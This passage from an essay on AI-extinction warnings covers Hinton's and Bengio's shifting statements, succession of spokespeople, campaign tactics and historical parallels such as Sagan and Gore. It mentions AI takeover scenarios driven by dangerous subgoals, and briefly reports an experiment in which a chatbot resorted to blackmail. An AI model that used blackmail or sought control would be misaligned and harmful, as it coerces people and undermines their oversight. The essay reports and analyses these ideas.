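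His advice to governments also became more definite. In an October 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises, he returned to the comparison with medicines and said that companies should have to prove an advanced AI system safe before releasing it. He also said that AI would not stop, and that it was too valuable to science, medicine and education for people to refuse it because of the risk. But in November, Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He doubted Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first.

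Slowing AI down and requiring proof of safety overlap, because a company that has to wait for approval will release its models later. But a senator who heard Hinton describe regulation as a steering wheel in September could reasonably ask in November whether he now wanted it to slow AI down.

### The 1% headline

On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of human extinction seemed reasonable, although nobody really knows how to estimate it. He thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In October he defended the 10% figure in the *Guardian* with his comparison to a bus. A week later, the headline of Alpañés's article in *El País* quoted Hinton as saying he wasn't a doomer and thought there was "a 1% chance it will destroy us".

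He seems more likely to have meant the 1% as a minimum than as a considered estimate. If it was his estimate, he had cut it by nine-tenths within days, without any obvious new evidence. He then told Kennedy in November that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reported him putting the chance of a takeover at more than 1% and less than 99%. That range rules out only near-certainty in either direction, and a headline giving just one end of it would badly misrepresent him.

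Whatever Hinton meant, Jensen Huang can now quote Hinton's 1% figure against his 10% figure. An institution would have issued a correction, but Hinton has no press office to catch such discrepancies.

The headline of Kennedy's article was about an AI "Chernobyl". Humanity survived the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station and learned from it, but the extinction warning is about a disaster that may leave no second chance. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought Hinton was hopeful in June, nearly relaxed in October and predicting a nuclear-style accident in November. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) had already described his warnings as "getting more dire by the day", only two months after he proposed his first solution.

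### Bengio's own remedy

In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic, and that telling people they were doomed wouldn't help. He had joined the call for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. His optimism didn't last, and Fortune (2026) describes him as having felt "desperate" before his outlook improved "by a big margin" during 2025.

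He credits the improvement to his own research. LawZero, which he launched in June 2025, is trying to develop the kind of AI that Hinton called an oracle. Such a system would have no goals to pursue in the world, so it would have no reason to form the dangerous subgoals in Hinton's argument. It might not stay that way, since a company could easily connect a very good predictor to software that acts on its predictions. Companies that make money from AI agents also might not want it.

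Bengio has given a reason for his change of mind that other researchers can examine. But the reason is a technique he invented, so he may judge it too favorably. Hinton gave the same technique as one of two reasons for his own optimism, so the two men's optimism is not independent. If the technique fails, both will have to revise their views.

Running an organisation has also made it harder for Bengio to answer critics who think the same few donors pay for all the warnings. In 2023 he could tell Brownell that he wasn't affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, but the institute now helps fund his organisation, LawZero. LawZero's other funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Gates Foundation.

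### From warning to building

Elon Musk and Sam Altman changed their actions more than their message. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2015, they and several others founded OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that part of the motivation was Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the extinction argument to general readers.

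Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that an agency should license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing AI would be disastrous. By September 2026 he was backing Anthropic's call for a slowdown.

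Warning about AI can be consistent with building it. If somebody will develop dangerous AI anyway, it may be better for careful people to do it first. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and it gives people who fear AI a reason to speed up its development. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, observed that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, outsiders might suspect that something had gone wrong.

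Hinton has also had a conflict of interest, though a much smaller one than someone running OpenAI has. In May 2023 he said he would keep his investment in Cohere, an AI company, because language models had many helpful uses. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was meanwhile calling talk of an extinction-level event unproductive and harmful to practical policy. A reporter should check whether Hinton still has the investment before presenting him as having no financial interest in AI.

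### What their followers are left with

Hinton's message looks steadier when the questions are kept apart.

| Question | Hinton in 2023 | Hinton in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI take control and get rid of people? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a way to prevent it? | None that he could see | Possibly two, both unproven |
| What should governments do? | No simple proposal | Require proof of safety before release |
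| Does he regret his work? | Not really | To some extent |

Only the first row is the extinction warning, and it hasn't changed. The second and third rows have changed, as one would hope after someone has spent three years thinking about a problem. He also admits that he used to see no solution, so he isn't hiding that he changed his mind.

The last row records a change of feeling. In 2023 he said he had no real regrets because he had thought the danger was a long way off. In November 2026 a TechRadar headline quoted him as saying "It might be that we would have been better off never developing ...". The month before, he had told the podcast host Nayeema Raza that he uses GPT for research, and that it had tested a 30-year-old idea of his in minutes instead of about a week. That is compatible with the later remark, since people can use something they wish nobody had invented.

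Hinton's estimate of the risk stayed at 10% to 20% while he became more hopeful about solutions. This could be consistent, because he also came to expect superintelligence sooner, which pushes the risk up. Suppose the risk over some period is the chance that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then destroys humanity. If, to use invented figures, the first rises from 40% to 80% and the second falls from 40% to 20%, the risk is 16% both before and after. Hinton also calls his estimate a guess, so he may simply not adjust it when his opinions change slightly.

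Someone who understands the argument about subgoals can work most of this out, but someone who only trusts Hinton has to choose among his statements, and will probably settle on the latest or most memorable one. Musk's followers have a harder problem. If they accepted his 2014 warning on his authority, they would have to conclude from his conduct since then both that AI is extremely dangerous and that it is sensible to start a company to build it.

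### Charisma without an office

Hinton turns 79 in December 2026. Max Weber gave the classic account of what happens to a cause when it loses a leading figure. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he argued that charismatic authority rests on followers' belief in one person's exceptional qualities, so it can't outlast that person in its original form. But the followers, and the people who make their living from the cause, want it to continue. They turn the leader's personal authority into something lasting, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

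He described several ways of doing it. Followers can search for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama. The leader can name a successor, or the leader's staff can choose one. Authority can pass down a family. A ritual can also attach authority to an office, so that people obey a bishop because of his position rather than his personal qualities.

AI safety has no office of this kind. Hinton could name Bengio, who is 16 years younger, as his successor, but reporters would be free to ignore the choice. Scientific prizes are the nearest thing to a ritual, but no jury awards one for views on extinction. A panel whose leaders serve fixed terms, like the UN's climate panel, would come closer to the kind of office Weber described.

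Bengio has taken a step in that direction. LawZero has a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. Its members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The board could appoint a successor if Bengio left, but LawZero's research is still his, and the successor wouldn't inherit the standing that his Turing Award gives him.

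### What happens when star scientists die

Hinton told Zhao (2025) that his absence would have delayed AI by only a week or two, and that the media are nearly always wrong to credit one person with a scientific advance. He is probably being modest. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors have used early deaths as natural experiments to measure how the loss of one eminent scientist affects others. Unexpected deaths suit this purpose better than retirements, since a star may retire because the field is already in decline, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

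*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. It compared their co-authors with co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive. The two groups of co-authors were matched in broad bands by characteristics such as career stage and how they had collaborated with the star. After a star died, co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The loss was concentrated more among those who worked on closely related ideas than among those who had worked near the star. This suggests that co-authors lost the star's ideas as well as an influential friend.

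Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then looked at whole fields, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They used the related-articles method of PubMed, a medical database, to identify the small fields around the papers of 452 stars who died while still doing research, and compared these with similar fields whose stars were alive. After a star died, former collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most came from other fields and weren't the star's established rivals.

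The researchers concluded that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leader who is still in the field. They also found that fewer outsiders entered the field when the leader's collaborators were a close-knit group or had influence over journals and grants.

An optimist could infer that new people, some of whom are holding back now, will come forward once Hinton has gone. This could be partly right, because reporters have little reason to find out what a 35-year-old researcher thinks while they can call a Nobel laureate.

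But a stranger can publish a paper much more easily than get on *Newsnight*, because journals consider articles by unknown researchers, while television producers choose guests for their fame. The newcomers in Azoulay's fields also changed the subject, which was good for medicine but might not suit a campaign. If the next spokespeople for AI safety talk mainly about jobs and children, interest in AI policy could rise while the extinction warning fades. The deaths Azoulay studied also ended active research careers, whereas Hinton's public role depends on work he did long ago and on the story of an inventor who turned against his invention. Younger researchers who continue his work can't take over that story.

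### Lectures, letters and videos

One way to spread the role is to lend a famous name to other speakers. The Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto, use Hinton's name to draw an audience for other researchers' ideas. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley gave the first in 2024, and Owain Evans, another safety researcher decades younger than Hinton, gave them in 2025. The press may still focus on Hinton. Ma's (2025) article about his predictions, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, used a photograph from the 2025 lectures whose caption names Hinton, who was attending, but not Evans.

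On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter relied on the signatories' numbers and inside knowledge rather than on a few famous names. One signatory's bad forecast can't discredit all of them, and their employers can't easily call them ignorant of the technology.

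Yet it was the resignation of one employee, Jacob Coxon, that alarmed Congress six weeks later. Unlike a petition, his resignation gave reporters a story they could tell in a sentence. Even then, the press went back to Hinton. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) names him in the headline, although the warning in the line below, that AI could kill everyone within ten years, came from Coxon.

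Campaigners have also begun to pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

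These creators reach people whom Hinton doesn't. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, was born in Kenya and posts mainly about work, and about 70% of her audience are women. But high view counts don't show that viewers were persuaded, and the sponsors can't be sure what message they are paying for. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

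A creator's mistake is much less of a problem than a Nobel laureate's, so long as the damage doesn't spread to other speakers. Sponsorship makes the damage more likely to spread, because viewers who learn that the same two or three organisations paid for several videos may discount all of them. David Sacks already talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### Whether to build a mass movement

A larger step would be to organise the public, so that politicians hear from voters instead of professors. The policy writer Anton Leicht opposed this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), predicting that the movement's founders would lose control of the message.

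Leicht's main reason is that AI policy has to keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit on the computing power used in training, would already have been campaigning for something unworkable. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but supporters who joined because of it feel betrayed. Campaigners for road safety can move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can see whether fewer people die. AI safety campaigners could not show their supporters a fall in the risk of extinction, because it is invisible. He expects the movement to get stuck on old demands or drift towards more popular causes, such as general hostility to technology companies.

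He also thinks a movement would damage the unprompted public support for regulation and the expert credibility that AI safety already has. That support helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the ban's defenders could have called it fake if campaigners had organised it. Experts would lose credibility whenever a protester said something foolish. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart, and in AI safety radicals and moderates often share donors.

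Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued the opposite in spring 2026. It pointed out that a small group of well-connected experts has already tried and failed to get AI regulated from the inside, while a political fund backed by investors and AI executives has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First says Congress will pass some AI legislation whatever happens, and the constituencies that get involved will shape it. Existential risk already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so a coalition can hardly lower its ranking.

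Both sides could cite events from that spring. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March attracted at most a couple of hundred people, most of them men. In April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the campaign group PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", the guilt by association that Leicht had warned of. The Transformer article presents the attack as a possible result of frightening people without giving them anything useful to do, and adds that decades of climate activism haven't led to comparable violence against oil executives.

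John Sherman, a former television producer who had known nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky, seemed well suited to speaking to ordinary people. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language and had meant shutting them down. The episode did the organisation little lasting harm, perhaps because he wasn't yet famous.

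Leicht's argument about demands going out of date is persuasive. Hinton went from having no proposal to backing drug-style approval for AI in three years, and nobody accused him of betrayal. An organisation with a million members would have found that change much harder. But Leicht's argument also depends on experts' credibility remaining high, and that credibility is concentrated in a few people who are getting older. Leicht told Transformer that he had no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

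Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on laws against sexual images of children, or groups for workers and artists. McCoy and Sherman also want to start with jobs and children. They disagree with Leicht mainly about whether these groups should join together under the name of AI safety. Separate groups would probably be better for a movement worried about depending on a few eminent people, because a scandal in one group would do less harm to the others, but none of them would have much reason to mention extinction.

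### Who can afford to speak

Eminent spokespeople who have retired cannot be fired, an advantage that younger ones will find hard to match. Hinton, for example, has left Google and is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of its models, and that talking to METR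 was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Both could be partly true, since a company may have real secrets to protect and also enforce its rules more strictly against people who annoy it. There is no sign that the dismissals were connected to the July letter. But employees can become more careful without knowing who was right. A researcher who needs the salary and is deciding whether to speak to an evaluator, let alone a reporter, will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs.

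Hinton's freedom also leaves him dependent on insiders to tell him what the unreleased models can do. They need him, or someone like him, to repeat it where their employers can't punish anyone. He did this rather well when he told *Newsnight* that Coxon's estimate was reasonable.

Coxon could speak freely only because he had resigned, and what he knows about Anthropic's models will be out of date within a year or so. Other people will resign after him, and the press may come to treat them as a series of witnesses instead of waiting for another Hinton. That would be a wasteful kind of succession, since each witness has to give up a career to testify. Leicht, who counts whistleblower protection among the modest policies, is surely right that it could never inspire a crowd. But if it covered conversations with outside evaluators, the people best placed to take over from Hinton could warn the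 public without first losing their jobs.

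## Earlier scientific warnings led by famous scientists

Carl Sagan, Paul Ehrlich and Al Gore each became the public face of a warning about the planet, and Rajendra Pachauri chaired the UN panel that assesses climate science. All four ran into trouble that opponents could use against their cause. Their cases show what happens over decades, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't, but there is no way to know how each cause would have done without its famous advocate.

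### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Carl Sagan was an astronomer whose television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the best-known scientists in the United States. In December 1983 he, Richard Turco and three other scientists published *Nuclear winter* in the journal *Science*. They used computer models of volcanic eruptions to estimate how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In many of the wars they simulated, daylight fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They called these results "necessarily imprecise".

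The nuclear winter warning was also about extinction, since the scientists thought it possible that nobody would survive. Sagan took it to the popular media in October, two months before the paper came out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. In a policy essay, Sagan (1983) argued that governments should cut their nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could conceivably cause such a catastrophe.

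The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) points out that Teller didn't deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know. American and international agencies then paid for several large studies, which predicted less extreme cold than the 1983 paper but still catastrophic freezing after a war between the superpowers. By the end of the decade, other researchers had corrected Sagan's main claim but largely upheld it.

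In January 1991, as Iraqi troops were starting to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan made a forecast that anyone could check within months. He said on ABC's *Nightline* that the effects would be "very similar" to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a year without a summer. Zimmer (1992) reported that Sagan thought failed harvests were likely in South Asia and possible across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

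Kuwait was sometimes much colder than normal, but the Asian monsoon arrived and the hemisphere didn't cool. Smoke has to rise seven or eight miles to cause a nuclear winter, and the smoke from Kuwait never got above three or four. Sagan and his colleagues had expected black soot to absorb sunlight, warm up and rise higher. The soot was about half as dark as expected, so it absorbed less heat. It also mixed with water, which the modellers had assumed it would repel, so rain probably washed it out of the air sooner.

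Turco called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant", because the fires produced less than 1% of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war. But Sagan had made the comparison himself. According to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), he wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the smoke could cool much of the hemisphere and demonstrate the theory. He would presumably have counted failed harvests in the theory's favour, so his opponents could fairly count the monsoon against it, though only as weak evidence. The fires showed that some of the theory's assumptions about smoke were wrong, and researchers told Zimmer they would have to revise those figures but the basic theory wouldn't change.

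Television made the mistake worse. Sagan spoke on *Nightline* for about two minutes, and Turco complained that on such programmes the qualifications drop out and "you get saddled with one prediction". Scientific opinion varied widely at the time. British and German teams had predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon, which is close to what happened, but the public remembered other predictions.

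Sagan's opponent on *Nightline* was the physicist Fred Singer, who later disputed global warming as well. In an article for the Independent Institute, Singer called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science" and said his work on it had helped his later research on global warming. Twenty-seven years after the Kuwait forecast, American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) used it to argue against climate models that Sagan had nothing to do with. It said Sagan's television series had given him an "outsized reputation". Its criticism of the 1983 model is fair, since that model had only one dimension, height, but later researchers have used three-dimensional models.

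Scientists and politicians paid little attention to nuclear winter for nearly two decades. Ross attributes this to the end of the Cold War and the arms reduction treaties, not to Sagan's mistaken forecast about the Kuwait oil fires. In 2007, eleven years after Sagan's death, several of the scientists who had worked on the subject in the 1980s took it up again. In the fields Azoulay studied, by contrast, the new work after a star's death came mostly from outsiders. The returning scientists found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the planet enough to harm agriculture, and that a war between the United States and Russia could cause cooling as severe as the last ice age, even with arsenals much smaller than in the 1980s.

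Scientists at the American weapons laboratories still dispute this. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) didn't settle the argument. Existing studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

The theory therefore survived Sagan's bad forecast and his death, but public interest in it did not recover as well. Ross notes that research during the Obama years drew little attention from Washington or the American public, partly because relations between the great powers were calm. It probably also mattered that nobody involved was nearly as famous as Sagan.

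### Paul Ehrlich's famines and his bet

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, was in a worse position than Sagan because the forecast that failed was his warning itself. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The famines of that decade were far smaller. Farmers used fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice to grow far more food, and the world's population has more than doubled since the book came out.

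In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet against anyone who thought the world was running out of resources. As the environmental scientist Donella Meadows described the terms, the other party could choose any resource and any future date. If the price had risen by then, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, he would collect it. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980 and agreed to compare prices in 1990, after correcting for inflation.

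All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich owed Simon $576.07. WUTC (2014), a public radio station, broadcast an account that put the average price drop at 50%, while Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives 36%. The lower figure fits the payment, since $1,000 in 1980 was worth nearly $1,600 in 1990, and $576 is about 36% of that.

The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Our World in Data points out that Simon was a bit lucky with nickel and chromium, both of which would have cost more than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier. The prices of all five metals have varied a lot since 1900, so price changes over a single decade are poor evidence of whether resources are running out. The bet also didn't test whether people would starve. Ehrlich's famine forecast would have been just as wrong if tin had become scarce and expensive and he had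 won money on it.

Still, Ehrlich chose the metals and the date. He treated prices as a test of his worldview, as Sagan did with the Kuwaiti smoke, and neither could convincingly call the test irrelevant after failing it. Simon expected to win because people look for substitutes and new supplies when something becomes scarce. His success is some evidence for that explanation, but it doesn't prove that the explanation will always hold.

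Human Progress, a website that argues that resources are becoming more abundant, was still citing the bet in January 2025, more than 34 years after Ehrlich paid. The bet is a useful anecdote for opponents of environmentalists because it has two named men, a deadline and an exact sum. A reader can repeat it without knowing anything about metals or famine, just as Huang's listeners need no knowledge of AI to repeat the story of the radiologists.

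Environmentalism survived Ehrlich's mistakes, but the campaign against population growth fared much worse, and environmental groups now talk far more about climate change. Ehrlich's failed forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because birth rates have fallen in most of the world since 1968, which removed much of the reason for the campaign. A movement whose main forecast fails may lose support because people stop trusting its spokesperson or because the danger has shrunk, and in Ehrlich's case both happened at about the same time.

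### Al Gore and Republican doubt

Gore is a politician, not a scientist, and his facts held up better than Ehrlich's. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and the next year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the UN climate panel. *Ten years on* (Cook, 2016) cites a survey of members of two American scientific societies in which 72% of those who had seen and rated the film called it somewhat or very reliable. Gore's case helps separate the problem of a spokesperson being wrong from the problem of a spokesperson being disliked, because he was mostly right but nearly half his audience disliked him before he spoke.

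Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Democratic politicians provoked much of this. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, then used software to count the political messages in news coverage over the same period. Scepticism rose and fell with messages from party politicians, especially Democrats. To test whether the messages caused these changes, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and the results supported their explanation.

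In The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, the same researchers measured the share of climate change stories in which Gore appeared.

| Outlets | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| Network television | 16% | 23% |
| Highest-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |

Fox News, whose viewers are mostly conservative, featured Al Gore far more than the other outlets did. Senator Jim Inhofe, the leading Republican who denied climate change, appeared in none of its climate stories in 2006 and in 1% of them in 2007. Only a small fraction of Republican politicians' messages in the news explicitly rejected the scientific consensus. Many Republican voters may therefore have chosen their position by opposing a Democrat they disliked. The researchers conclude that Gore "likely played a role".

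The sociologist Robert Brulle strongly disagrees. In his study of what drives American attitudes, polarisation fell after the film's release, and the positions of Democratic and Republican leaders were the main cause of the public's division. Cook quotes Brulle as saying that this should "close down forever" the idea that Gore was to blame. But the Breakthrough Institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) cites Gallup and Pew polls in which the gap between the parties grew significantly on several questions in the two years after the film. The two sides used different measures, and neither can show how opinion would have changed without the film.

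Republican leaders can also create doubt about climate change without a Democrat's involvement. Meyer (2018) compared states where a Republican narrowly won the governorship with states where one narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close races, so the states should be alike in other ways. A Republican victory made Republican voters 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who follow the news are especially likely to doubt climate change, but that following the news has no influence on whether they accept evolution, which politicians discuss much less.

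On this evidence, Gore probably sped up a partisan split that would have happened anyway. If he had stayed silent, another Democrat would have taken up the subject, and Republican leaders would still have had donors and voters with reasons to resist. AI is at an earlier stage, since Republican and Democratic voters are still almost equally worried about it. Hinton's insult to Trump gave Republicans the kind of signal Gore gave them by being a Democrat. But Bernie Sanders is a closer parallel to Gore because he is also a politician. If most news stories about extinction eventually feature Sanders, how Hinton behaves may matter little.

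The film also helped the cause somewhat. Pew found that the share of Americans who attributed global warming to human activity rose from 41% to 50% in the months after its release. Purchases of carbon offsets rose by 50% in areas where cinemas showed it, though a year later there was little difference. Its most lasting effect may have been on a few people who took up the work themselves. Cook, for instance, began arguing with relatives about the climate after seeing it, founded the website Skeptical Science and became a researcher in climate communication. He is not a neutral judge of the film, but he is a good example of a recruit who learned the evidence and no longer relies on Gore for it.

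Critics are still arguing about *An Inconvenient Truth* twenty years after its release. The Washington Examiner's *An Inconvenient Truth at 20* calls the film a "hoax in hindsight". In *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later*, Pielke says he thinks the accuracy of individual claims matters less than Gore's appeal to scientists to get involved in politics, which Pielke believes brought partisanship into scientific institutions. If Pielke is right, the damage went well beyond Gore's reputation, and the scientists who followed Gore's advice share the responsibility.

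### Greta Thunberg and willing audiences

Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist who began the school strikes for the climate as a teenager, had no scientific credentials and, unlike Gore, had never held political office. *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues, 2021) used a nationally representative survey of 1,303 American adults from November 2019. Respondents rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how familiar they were with her and how likely they were to take steps such as attending a rally or choosing a candidate because of global warming.

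Each extra point of familiarity with Thunberg was associated with 0.15 points more willingness to act, after adjusting for age and political ideology. Adjusting for general support for climate activists as well reduced this to 0.10, which means someone extremely familiar with her would score 0.4 points higher than an otherwise similar person who had never heard of her. Participants' belief that people like them could achieve something by working together partly explained the link. Thunberg encourages this belief in her speeches.

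The survey can't show that Greta Thunberg caused any of this, because people who already follow climate news will know her name and also be more willing to act. The Conversation's *Greta Thunberg effect* acknowledges that she may not be the cause.

Among liberals, familiarity with Thunberg had a clear direct link with willingness to act, while among conservatives the direct link was practically zero. It wasn't negative, even though Trump had publicly mocked her. Knowing about Thunberg seems not to have put conservatives off acting, perhaps because few of them had intended to act in the first place. Respondents' age made no measurable difference. This suggests that an advocate need not be close to the audience in age, which is mildly encouraging for a 78-year-old trying to reach the young.

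A famous person can mobilise people who are already inclined to agree. That has some value for AI safety, whose supporters have few ways to act on their concern, but it wouldn't by itself win over a Senate where both parties have to agree.

### The climate panel after Rajendra Pachauri

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research for governments and has hundreds of authors. Pachauri became its chair in 2002. In its 2007 report, the panel wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the panel acknowledged the error, it and the United Nations commissioned an outside review from the InterAcademy Council, an umbrella body for the world's science academies. Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General signed the request on 10 March 2010, according to the IPCC.

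Critics also accused Pachauri of a conflict of interest because he had advised green energy companies and sat on their boards. He replied that he had given away all the money. Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* reported that the reviewers had no mandate to investigate these allegations, but that they found the panel had no rigorous conflict-of-interest policy and told it to adopt one covering the chair as well as the authors.

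The InterAcademy Council also thought two six-year terms were too long for a chair. It recommended appointing a full-time executive director and limiting each chair to one assessment, so that each new report would benefit from a fresh approach. The council's committee called the assessment process a success overall. Inside Climate News reported in *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel* that the limit would force Pachauri out. He welcomed the recommendations but declined to resign.

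The panel discussed the review over the next two years and adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Pachauri remained chair until February 2015, when he resigned after a woman at the Delhi research institute he ran accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. Ismail El Gizouli of Sudan, one of the panel's vice-chairs, became acting chair. In October the member governments elected the South Korean economist Hoesung Lee. In December almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change. The panel later completed another full assessment under Lee.

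This was a fairly mild test. Pachauri's second term had only months left, and the accusation had nothing to do with the climate. A chair who had faked temperature records would have done far more harm. But this is the only one of these cases in which the movement suddenly lost its leading figure. Replacing him took one day to begin and eight months to finish. Most people who accept what the panel says about warming probably couldn't name Lee, so they had no reason to change their minds when he replaced Pachauri, or when Jim Skea replaced him in 2023.

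### What made the difference

The theory of nuclear winter seems to have survived because other people could check the published work behind it. When the Kuwaiti smoke stayed low, modellers could identify the wrong assumptions, change the figures and rerun the calculation. They could do this without Sagan's help and without agreeing with him about disarmament. Ehrlich's famine forecast was harder to revise because it specified a decade and a death toll, and it had proved false by the end of that decade.

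Mistakes also did less damage when they had little bearing on the main claim. The 2035 date for the glaciers was one error in a report of several thousand pages, and removing it did not weaken the case for human-caused warming. Sagan's mistake about the Kuwait oil fires had more bearing on the case for nuclear winter, partly because he had presented the fires as a demonstration of it. By this measure, Hinton's mistake about radiologists should be fairly harmless, since he never offered it as a demonstration of what superintelligence would do.

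Only the climate panel had rules for replacing its leader, so the evidence that such rules help comes from a single case. Nuclear winter research survived without them, but little of it was done for almost twenty years. A campaign whose members believe they have only a few years to act couldn't wait that long.

Gore had decades of published climate science and the panel behind him, and the failures of individual forecasts were minor, yet Republicans grew more sceptical. Even with strong evidence and good institutions, experts can continue to accept a claim while half the public stops listening. Correcting a scientific error about soot is much easier than stopping voters from associating a subject with a party.

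These conclusions come from four cases that are well known because something went wrong and people kept arguing about it. A warning that was forgotten along with its spokesperson would be harder to find, so causes probably look more resilient here than they are. Other cases would give a more favorable impression. For example, scientists' simulations of ozone destruction in the 1970s were wildly inaccurate, as Zimmer notes, but the basic principle was right, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible.

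The four cases are also not independent. Ehrlich and Sagan wrote a paper together on the biological effects of nuclear war, Gore and the climate panel shared a Nobel Prize, and Singer attacked the warnings about both nuclear winter and global warming. All four belong to environmental politics, mostly in the United States, so the same supporters and opponents appear repeatedly.

### How AI differs

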